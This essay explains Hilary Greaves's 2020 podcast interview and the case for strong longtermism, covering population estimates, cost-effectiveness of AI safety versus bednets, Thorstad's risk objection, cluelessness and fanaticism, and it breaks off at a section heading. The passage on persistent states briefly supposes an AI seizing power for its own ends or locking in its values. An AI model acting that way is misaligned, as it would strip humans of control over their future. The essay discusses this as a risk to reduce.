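# Hilary Greaves's 2020 interview on strong longtermism, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

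## The interview and the claim it discusses

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued for it at length in a September 2019 draft, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Greaves went through the argument, and some of her own doubts about it, in an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast released on 21 October 2020. The podcast covers the world's most pressing problems and how listeners can use their careers to work on them. The episode, *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, is by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris and runs to almost two and a half hours.

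Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, and Arden Koehler, who had recently finished a philosophy doctorate at New York University, interviewed Greaves. They spent the first half hour or so on the case for strong longtermism and the moral views that fit with it. They then discussed how little we know about the long-run effects of our actions, and how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. After that they turned to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an absurdly large reward in exchange for your wallet, and to a paper by Greaves and John Cusbert on whether existing can be better for a person than never having existed. They spent the last quarter of an hour on the research field that Greaves was trying to build.

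At the time of the interview, Greaves was the founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The contributor note that the Portobello Bookshop prints with *Essays on Longtermism* dates her directorship from 2017 to 2022, though the institute dates its own founding to 2018. When Koehler asked what the institute's research had changed her mind about, Greaves could not name a conclusion she had reversed, but said she had a clearer sense of what the big questions depend on. The institute had no postdoctoral economists until about the month of the interview. Eva Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, credited Greaves with creating a community of philosophers and economists around the institute's subject. By the time it closed at the end of July 2025, the institute had run 20 academic workshops and a predoctoral programme in economics,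 with alumni at places including Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

### Some terms

An option's *expected value* is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation can pay for either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a vaccine project with a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives. The project's is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20 lives. By this measure the vaccine project is better, even though it will almost certainly fail. An option is best *ex ante* if it is best given what one knows when choosing, even if it turns out badly. Greaves and MacAskill usually measure ex ante value by expected value, but their definitions don't require this.

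*Axiological* claims are about which options are best, and *deontic* claims are about what we ought to do. A parent about to pay for a child's school trip could perhaps do more good by giving the money to a malaria charity. Most people think the parent may still pay for the trip. Consequentialists hold that we should always do whatever has the best consequences, so for them the best option is always the one we ought to choose. Greaves said in the interview that most moral philosophers are probably not consequentialists. That is why she and MacAskill argue first that options aimed at the far future are best, and only much later that we ought to choose them.

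Two terms come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the *total view*, a population is better the larger its sum of wellbeing. If ten people each have a wellbeing of 5, adding an eleventh at the same level raises the total from 50 to 55 and so makes the world better. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If the eleventh person is never born, it is hard to identify anyone who is worse off, so people who hold such views usually conclude that the smaller population is no worse. The difference matters a great deal for human extinction, which on the total view destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. It matters much less for a change that makes people happier who will exist anyway, since, as Greaves told Koehler, everyone agrees that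 this is an improvement.

### What Greaves meant by strong longtermism in 2020

Asked to define strong longtermism, Greaves gave the definition from the 2019 draft. Its axiological thesis is about a wide class of decisions. In each of these, according to the thesis, the best option ex ante is one of a small subset of options that do the most good in the very long run. The deontic thesis makes the same claim about the option one ought to choose. The very long run starts surprisingly far in the future, and the draft suggests 100 or even 1,000 years from now. The thesis is called "strong" because "longtermism" on its own usually means something more modest, such as urging politicians to look past the next election. Greaves had in mind a timescale nearer to a million years than to ten.

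People in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often say instead that most of the value of our actions lies in the far future. Greaves thinks this fails to capture what they are after. It only makes sense if there is a zero point from which to measure the value of a single action. Even if there is one, the definition has to compare options, because decisions depend on the differences between them. Suppose two projects are worth 5 and 8 in the near term, and each also has a far-future value of 1,000. Over 99% of the value of either project lies in the far future, but the far future gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so the choice depends entirely on their near-term value.

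The subset is there for another reason. Greaves and MacAskill considered saying that the best option is almost always the very best one for the long run, and dropped the idea because longtermists don't normally mean to claim it. A slight adjustment to a plan might cost the far future next to nothing and do a great deal for people now. Some invented numbers show the problem:

| Option | Near-future value | Far-future value | Total |
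|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| B | 50 | 999 | 1,049 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Option A does the most for the far future, but B is the best overall because it gives up one unit there and gains 49 in the near term. A strong longtermist can still choose B. The thesis is only that one can find B by first ruling out options like C, then weighing near-term effects among the few that remain. Greaves saw this as the thesis's practical use in a complicated world, since it makes the search manageable. In the draft, she and MacAskill describe short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers", which is roughly their role in the choice between A and B.

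Greaves was not especially pleased with the definition. She had expected a tidy one, but after several versions with MacAskill she ended up with one she called "surprisingly messy". It leaves open how small a small subset is and how wide a wide class is.

Koehler also said it was odd that the thesis could be true in our situation and false in another, since moral theories are not usually like that. Greaves agreed, and said that strong longtermism isn't a moral theory. She placed it in applied ethics, where answers depend partly on which moral theory is right and partly on what people can do.

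### The definition of 2021

A revised version of the paper came out in June 2021 with a new definition. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, make two claims about the most important decision situations that people face today:

- Any option that comes close to being best overall also comes close to being best for the far future.
- Any option that comes close to being best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

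Whether an option is "close" to the best depends on what share of the greatest available benefit it delivers. The paper measures benefits against a status quo, usually a world where the money or time in question goes to waste. With a margin of 10%, the example in the table above passes both tests. A and B are the only options within 10% of the best total, and both are within 10% of the best far-future value. The far-future good is about 20 times the near-future good for B and 1,000 times for A.

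The requirement about size is new in the 2021 definition, and it excludes some cases that the 2020 definition allows. Suppose the best option for people alive now also happened to be the best for the far future, but with only slight benefits there. That case would satisfy the 2020 definition, even though near-term effects would account for nearly all of the option's value.

Greaves and MacAskill then reduce both claims to a single property, which they call *benefit ratio*. The largest far-future benefit that one can get without net harm in the near future has to be many times larger than the largest near-future benefit on offer. Call these F and N, and suppose that F is at least 10 times N. The derivation, from the paper's appendix, is short:

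1. An option that yields F without near-term harm is available, so the best option overall is worth at least F.
2. Any option within 10% of the best is therefore worth at least 0.9F.
3. At most N of that, which is no more than 0.1F, can come from the near future. At least 0.8F must come from the far future.
4. Since F is at least 10N, 0.9F is at least 9N. Subtract the near-future part, and at least 8N remains, which is eight or more times what the option does for the near future.

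However, an option might do even more than F for the far future by harming people now, and then 0.8F might not be close to the maximum. Greaves and MacAskill exclude such options when they derive the claim about closeness to the far-future best, and they think this does not weaken their argument. If they are right about that, the logic is hard to fault, and the serious disagreement is about whether F is many times N.

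The scope changed too. The draft's leading example was Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 to spend on whatever would most improve the world, and the argument extended from her case to a wide variety of other decisions. In the 2021 version, the main case is a whole society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, followed by individual giving and career choice. Greaves and MacAskill claim that these are the most important decisions anyone faces today, and that strong longtermism is therefore true even if the two claims hold for no other decisions. This makes the thesis easier to defend, since a critic can no longer refute it by listing ordinary choices to which the far future seems irrelevant. It also makes the thesis depend more on the judgement that these decisions matter most. I think the new definition is still imprecise, because "close", "much more" and "most important"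 all leave room for argument, but the first two now correspond to numbers that a reader can set.

The deontic thesis changed to match, becoming the claim that in those same situations one ought to choose an option that is close to best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

### How firmly the authors hold it

Greaves and MacAskill called the neglect of the very long-run future "a grave moral error" in 2019 and "a serious mistake" in 2021. The 2021 version also discusses objections more openly. Koehler had told Greaves that she was surprised to find nothing in the paper about cluelessness, the worry that we have no idea what our actions will do in the long run. The revision has a section on it, and another on fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous payoff over any certain modest good. The conclusion of the fanaticism section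 is explicitly tentative. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best longtermist projects. They say only that the world is clearly far below the level of spending at which it would stop being true.

They also list what they think are the weakest points in their case: the cost-effectiveness figures for particular projects, the treatment of cluelessness, and fanaticism. The list overlaps a good deal with the research Greaves had asked for at the end of the interview, on fanaticism, infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes if the universe contains infinite amounts of value) and how badly we predict events on very long timescales.

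Still, Greaves and MacAskill say in the 2021 paper that they will "defend" both versions of the thesis, and some readers took this to mean that they believed it. One of these readers put MacAskill in the "strong longtermism" camp in *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post in favour of giving the near and the far future roughly equal weight. MacAskill replied in the comments that a philosophy article argues forcefully for a particular view and is a poor guide to its authors' overall views. He and Greaves had written for academic philosophers and had not expected so many other people to read the paper. He had since suggested changing phrases like "defend strong longtermism" to "explore the case for strong longtermism", which he thought described the paper more accurately. He added that Greaves "really doesn't know whether she buys strong longtermism", because her view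 depends so heavily on how much a given amount of resources can reduce the risk of extinction.

This is MacAskill's account, given while Greaves was on holiday, but it fits what she had said herself. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, she admitted to a "gut resistance" to longtermism, with so many people suffering now in ways we know how to relieve. She took the feeling as a reason to find out where it comes from, not as evidence that the view is false. She was "at least pretty sympathetic" to the step from the axiological to the deontic thesis, and said that she and MacAskill had included it partly to provoke other philosophers into answering. She was most uncertain about whether anyone can improve the quality of life of far-future people without changing how many of them there are, and she warned that MacAskill might answer differently.

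The paper appeared in print in 2025 under its original title, as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 608-page open-access volume from Oxford University Press. The book, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), includes both supporters and critics of the view. In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney adopt the 2021 wording, on which impact on the far future is "the most important feature of our actions today", and distinguish a modest reading of it from a far-reaching one. They find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They leave open whether a more expansive form, which would continue to hold even if the world invested much more in longtermist priorities, is also plausible.

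## The argument from the size of the future, and what we cannot foresee

Greaves gave Koehler and colleagues a short version of the case for strong longtermism. It has four steps:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. The world may settle into one of several conditions that would last extremely long, and some of these are much better than others.
3. People alive today can make the better ones slightly more likely.
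4. Because so many people would live with the result, even a slight change in the probabilities has more expected value than the best project for the near future.

The last step is multiplication, so the case depends on the numbers used in the other three steps. Greaves and MacAskill supplied them in 2021. They assumed the total view for most of their calculations.

### How many future people

In the interview, Greaves put the expected number at about 10¹⁵. By 2021 the main estimate had risen to 10²⁴, a billion times higher. Greaves and MacAskill started from scenarios by the researcher Toby Newberry, who multiplied the number of centuries that civilisation might last by the number of lives each century could hold:

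| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Humanity settles the Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |

If conscious digital minds are possible, the last figure rises to 10⁴⁵.

An average over scenarios like these depends almost entirely on the largest one. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² people to it, whatever one believes about the other scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill therefore regard 10²⁴ as a cautious estimate. They also see why someone might distrust a case that rests on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they repeat their calculations with two lower estimates. The first, 10¹⁸, comes from a one-in-a-billion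 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything bigger. The second, 10¹⁴, excludes both space settlement and digital minds.

### Persistent states

The size of the future doesn't matter to a decision whose effects fade. Most effects do seem to fade, as far as anyone can predict, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that near-term effects make up most of the expected value of many choices. Their exception is the *persistent state*, a condition of the world that is expected to last extremely long once entered. Suppose the world is not yet in such a state but could soon enter a good or a bad one. An action that makes the good one more likely has effects that last as long as the state does.

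Extinction is the clearest example of a lasting change, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. In the interview, Greaves gave two others. A world government would have no rival countries to compete with, so a very good or very bad one might last indefinitely. Value systems spread from person to person, and which one becomes dominant may depend on early events. Greaves thought the most salient case was an AI that gains extreme power within the next century or two. Its values could determine the rest of history, and they might change much less than human values do, partly because AIs don't tend to die.

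Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. An AI might seize power for its own ends, or an authoritarian ruler who gets superintelligent AI first might use it to crush all opposition and then hand control to an AI successor with the same ideology. In both cases the future population could still be huge, and the concern is how well those people's lives would go.

### Lives per $100

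As a benchmark for the near future, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They leave out whatever the nets do in the long run. These are their estimates for three longtermist projects, in lives or the equivalent per $100:

| Project | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
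| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid figure has the firmest evidence. The chance that an asteroid over 10 km wide will hit the Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth, and that finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion.

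With 10¹⁴ future people, however, both asteroids and pandemics do worse than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument works even on this estimate, and only the AI figure supports that. They reach it as follows:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next century is 0.1%.
- Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.
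- With 10¹⁴ people to come, that is worth a billion lives. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 is worth 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as bednets.

Both inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Greaves and MacAskill call 0.1% highly conservative, because the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. They cite nothing for the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, and they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They also calculate that if the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it, $100 spent on AI safety is worth 0.001 lives, 25 times less than bednets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but concede that the issue is contentious. Dividing each original input by about 63 would be enough to bring AI safety level with bednets.

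The estimate also dates from a time when few people were funding AI safety, and Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument. They noted that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on the area, spent under $30 million a year on it. There is much more money now. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for AI that year at $34 million. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a single nonprofit, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as total spending rises, ten times the spending would reduce the estimate from 100 lives per $100 to 10. A thousand times the spending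 would reduce it to 0.1, only four times the bednet figure. These grants are far from a thousandfold increase, so they weaken the estimate but don't overturn it.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of Greaves's co-editors on *Essays on Longtermism*, accepts expected value and the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the calculation. People who want more spending to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or something comparably bad and irreversible) often say the risk is very high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replies that if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't survive long enough to have the vast future that was supposed to make the spending worthwhile.

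Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving this century, a 0.64 chance of surviving the next one as well, 0.512 for the one after that, and so on. These chances add up to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, it is worth 999 such centuries.

Suppose someone removes all of this century's risk and leaves later risk as it was. Humanity is sure to get through this century and can expect four more after it, so the expected total rises from four centuries to five. The gain would be one century whatever the constant level of risk. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 10 billion lives, which is many lives but far fewer than 10²⁴.

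The AI estimate looks very different in this model. Keep the assumption that $1 billion lowers this century's risk by 1 in 100,000, and let each century hold 10 billion lives:

| Constant risk per century | Centuries lost if extinction comes now | Lives per $100 on AI safety | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 | 2 times |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 400 times |

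At 20%, AI safety is still ahead, but not by the wide margin that strong longtermism requires. The table also shows that the 2021 figures are consistent only if the risk falls later. At 10 billion lives per century, an expected future of 10¹⁴ people requires a constant risk of about 0.01% per century, a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill assign to AI alone in the coming century.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model. Even if each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth only half of the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of the present century. Assuming a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level, makes a much larger difference. If risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls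 permanently to 0.01%, the future is worth about 6,400 times as much as the present century, and lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 160 times as much. If risk stays at 20% forever, the same cut is worth a tenth of the present century.

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is weak, but a longtermist doesn't need to be confident that we live in one. Someone who gives my two-century example a 1% chance, and otherwise expects 20% risk forever, should value that cut at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as someone who rules the example out would. Most of that gain disappears if risk falls but keeps returning to its present level.

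Assuming constant risk over very long periods also seems odd. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post on Thorstad's argument, pointed out that even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century makes it practically certain that humanity won't last ten billion years. The commenter found this absurd, given how far engineers have cut failure rates in aircraft and rockets, and that civilisation is actively trying to survive. I find this a persuasive reason not to be certain that risk will stay high, but a much weaker reason to expect it to fall almost to zero, because engineers make aircraft safer by learning from crashes, which we couldn't do after an extinction.

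The pandemic figures are vulnerable too. Greaves and MacAskill took them from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In one of that paper's models, pandemic preparedness saves a year of life for $18 to $50. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks the results. Adding a total existential risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. With a total risk of 1% instead of 20%, it is $1,800 to $5,000, still far more than the roughly $100 it costs the best global health charities.

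Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they don't directly cover a future in which billions live badly under an AI or a dictator. But a continuing risk of extinction would shorten that future too, which would reduce the value of improving it.

### Cluelessness

These calculations include only the effects that somebody thought of and quantified. Koehler and colleagues asked Greaves about the effects left out. She starts by distinguishing two kinds of cluelessness.

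If you help an old lady across the road, she may be in a better mood that day and have different conversations, and centuries later different people may exist as a result. Some philosophers conclude that we can never judge an action by its consequences. Greaves disagrees, because anything we can say about the remote effects of helping her applies just as well to not helping her. In such cases, which she calls *simple cluelessness*, the unknown effects are equally likely either way, so they cancel when we compare expected values.

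The effects of giving money for bednets are harder to assess. There are specific reasons to think that it will increase the population of the next generation, or damage the environment, and equally specific but different reasons to expect the opposite, and nothing guarantees that these cancel out. Whether giving seems good overall depends on exactly how plausible one finds each causal story. There is little evidence to go on, and Greaves said most of us feel we are making up the numbers. This problem is called *complex cluelessness*, and it still troubles her.

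Koehler suggested that cluelessness undermines longtermism, since the argument needs far-future benefits to be much larger than near-future ones and we may be unable to say what the ratio is. Greaves replied that cluelessness should make both confident longtermists and confident short-termists less confident. The short-run benefits of bednets are well known, but their total effect, which is what matters to anyone who cares about all the consequences, is as obscure as that of any longtermist project.

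I think this reply succeeds against people who say that we should buy bednets because the far future is hard to foresee. They still need a reason to ignore the nets' later effects. Koehler suggested that morality has to guide action, so it can't include effects that nobody can assess. Greaves doubted that this avoids the problem, because even a student who chooses a university purely for their own good can't foresee how the choice will turn out.

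But the reply doesn't show that strong longtermism is true. If nobody can tell whether the best options do much more good in the far future than in the near future, the thesis is unproven, even if short-termism is no better supported.

*Imprecise credences* add to the difficulty. Some philosophers think that when evidence is this thin, a rational person should have a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and should call one option better only if it is better on all of them. Suppose that, for a donor, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives on some functions and 0.001 on others. The same amount spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives in the short run on every function, so neither option is better. Adding the unknown long-run effects of the nets makes the functions differ even more. Cluelessness then affects both options equally, as Greaves said, but the donor has no reason to prefer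 either.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that no reasonable set of functions includes one on which AI safety is worth as little as 0.001 lives per $100. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that 0.001 is unreasonable as a single best guess. They also say that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work as likely to backfire as to succeed. That may well be right, but with imprecise credences, the comparison is unsettled if the work does more harm than good on even one reasonable function. Greaves doubts imprecise credences themselves, and told Koehler that they look appealing until one tries to write down a decision theory to go with them.

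*Unawareness* is a further problem, because some considerations have not occurred to anyone yet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the value of an earlier scientific revolution. We may be in a similar position. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one can add a catch-all possibility, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", to the calculation and still act rationally on what one knows. They say their own estimates are reasonable after allowing for this.

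But the donor still has to give the catch-all a value for each option, and it is hard to see where that value could come from. If the unknown considerations are as likely to favour bednets as AI safety, they cancel, as with the old lady. Otherwise, the donor has to make up numbers again. The medieval longtermists could also have added a catch-all, judged it neutral and carried on. Their choice might have been rational given what they knew, but that gives little reassurance to anyone who wants the far future to go well.

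Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no project now beats bednets, society could fund research to find one that does, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. On their view, a critic who says that the far future is intractable must also show that nobody is likely to discover a worthwhile project later. Greaves said in the interview that she still supported funding such research, but she also told Koehler and colleagues that all the evidence she could gather in her lifetime would plainly not settle some of these questions.

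### How much the argument supports

Even if the standard argument survives these objections, it supports only what Greaves and Tarsney call *minimal longtermism*. This is the view that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers to put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technology. The argument is limited in three ways.

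The argument applies to few kinds of project. Greaves and Tarsney find a fairly robust case for reducing technological risks, and see some promise in space settlement and in investing money for later philanthropists to spend. They are very uncertain about trying to improve values or political institutions permanently, because huge numbers of people have been trying to change these in conflicting ways for thousands of years and no clear mechanism would make an improvement last. That casts doubt on two of the examples Greaves gave in 2020, world government and value systems, except perhaps where an AI supplies the mechanism. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by contrast, argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value.

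It also covers few decisions. A transport minister can't give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, and a nuclear treaty isn't among the options of someone choosing breakfast. The choice of breakfast may still matter to the far future through its tiny effects on savings and productivity. Greaves and Tarsney call that reasoning suggestive but inconclusive.

Finally, it may require only a modest amount of money. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk, and that both this spending and ordinary consumption have logarithmic returns, so doubling either halves the value of the next dollar spent on it. If an extra dollar for risk reduction now does 10 times as much good as a dollar for someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about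 71%. Both ratios have supporters among longtermists, so the same argument could justify a small change in budgets or a complete reorganisation of the economy.

The uncertainty about such ratios helps explain why Greaves and MacAskill list the cost-effectiveness figures and cluelessness among the weak points of their case. They also list fanaticism, and their own AI estimate shows why. By that estimate, a $100 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

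## Tiny probabilities, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

On an expected value calculation, a one-in-a-trillion chance can outweigh a certainty if the payoff is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving 1,000 lives for sure with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die without saving anyone else, and many people who otherwise favor expected value reasoning are reluctant to do that.

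### The mugging

Wiblin put a more bizarre case to Greaves, in which a stranger stops you in the street and promises to create an enormous amount of pleasure if you hand over your wallet. When you doubt it, the stranger claims to be a magic person with access to all the dimensions and offers a new universe filled with good things. You still think this incredibly unlikely, so the stranger offers ten times as much, and keeps raising the offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described the problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009, with Blaise Pascal as the victim.

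Suppose your wallet is worth 100 units of value to you, the stranger first offers 10¹⁵ units, and you think there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he will deliver. The expected value of the offer is then 0.00001 units. If your credence stays the same, raising the offer tenfold eight times brings its expected value to 1,000 units, and you should pay. Becoming more sceptical as the offers grow may only delay this. If your credence halves with each raise, the expected value still grows fivefold, and it exceeds the value of your wallet at the eleventh raise. To keep that from happening, your credence must keep falling about as fast as the offer rises, and it is hard to see why it should, since someone who could make one universe could presumably make ten.

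Greaves said she had no preferred solution. She understood why people look for alternatives to expected utility theory, which ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility, but she hadn't seen one that works. Koehler wondered if she might hand over the wallet, since some people think longtermists reason in a similar way. Greaves said that paying was not "obviously crazy". Here plausible principles lead to an apparently absurd conclusion, and she thought the right response is sometimes to ask whether the conclusion really is absurd. She didn't want to judge rashly where the argument fails.

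Greaves did feel some difference between the mugging and longtermism, but didn't know how much of it came from the sense that the mugger is trying to trick you. Someone working to reduce extinction risk is dealing with nature rather than a con artist. The difference may not be only psychological. A liar can easily name any number, so an offer that grows whenever you refuse is evidence of lying, which is a reason to lower your credence that the mugger will deliver. That reason doesn't apply to a probability estimated from a survey of asteroids.

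### Ignoring small probabilities

An obvious response is to set a threshold, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and ignore anything less probable. Greaves objects that one can always divide the possibilities finely enough for each to fall below the threshold. In 400 coin tosses, each exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, yet one of them is certain to occur. If each sequence wins a slightly different prize of at least £1,000, someone who ignores every outcome below the threshold has no reason to play.

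If similar outcomes are grouped together, whether a probability falls below the threshold depends on how they are grouped. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider a one-in-two chance of ten more years of happy life. That probability is far above any sensible threshold if the ten years count as a single outcome, but they could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold.

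*Tail discounting* avoids this problem. It works as follows, with a threshold of one in a million:

1. List a gamble's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Set aside the outcomes at the top for which the chance of doing at least that well is below one in a million. Do the same at the bottom, for the chance of doing at least that badly.
3. Compare gambles by the expected value of what remains, and use the outcomes set aside only to break ties.

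In the coin game, this removes only the very best and very worst prizes, however finely you divide the rest. The mugger's new universe is in the top millionth, so you keep your wallet. Another version ignores improbable states of the world instead of extreme outcomes. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that can lead to circular preferences or violate dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good if it does at least as well whatever happens.

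Tail discounting has its own problems. Near the threshold, a tiny difference in probability matters more than any difference in payoff. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The view also doesn't eliminate long shots. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the threshold is 0.00001, any certain good is still worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger one. Anyone who objects to gambling on a probability just below the threshold will probably object to this gamble too.

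Discounting tiny probabilities might also weaken longtermism less than its supporters or critics expect. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, examines several ways this could undermine the view, and a forum *Summary* of the paper gives her replies. Tail discounting doesn't remove extinction from the calculation, because outcomes both better and worse than extinction plausibly have meaningful chances of occurring. And even without unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds, she finds that humanity would probably last long enough for longtermism to be true. But the margin is much smaller without those scenarios. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that excludes them, further spending on asteroids or pandemics does less good than spending on bednets, and only AI safety does more.

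### A chain of gambles

Beckstead and Thomas's argument against refusing long shots applies to any way of refusing them. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability another 0.1% lower. After 50,000 trades, your chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

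The chance falls faster if each trade multiplies it by 0.99:

| Trades | Happy years on offer | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in a billion |

Each trade looks like a bargain, yet hardly anyone would swap the first ticket for the last. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must accept one of three things:

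- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness. However good a certain payoff is, and however small a probability, there is some finite payoff that would be better to have at that probability.
- **Timidity**. Sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- **Intransitivity**. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

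If you are never timid, there is always a payoff large enough to make the next small drop in probability worthwhile. A finite number of drops takes you from certainty to any probability above zero, and by transitivity the last gamble is better than the sure thing. This argument doesn't assume expected value, so rejecting expected value is not enough to avoid fanaticism.

Timidity, which may seem the most sensible of the three, may require you to give up a huge gain to avoid a tiny harm. If the value of extra happy years has an upper limit, at some point a further trade gains you almost nothing. Suppose 10¹⁰ years takes you very close to that limit, and you have to choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A believer in the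 limit may have to choose the first bet to avoid the extra second.

A limit on how good the whole world can be also makes our choices depend on events we can't affect. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world might already be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find a similar dependence in every timid theory, unless it discounts distant goods.

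Another of their arguments starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It seems clearly better if a win instead saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. The same kind of change can be repeated, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and the bad result saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle, in which case it must also imply that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

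Fanaticism has serious problems too. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. The game is better than any prize it can pay, so whatever you win, you should want to swap it for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory faces a version of this problem unless it gives up an even more basic dominance principle.

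They also show that, on weak assumptions, fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. This is awkward for longtermists who rely on fanaticism to defend prioritizing the far future, because the usual estimates of that future's value are enormous but finite, and a tiny chance of infinite happiness could outweigh all of it.

### For and against fanaticism

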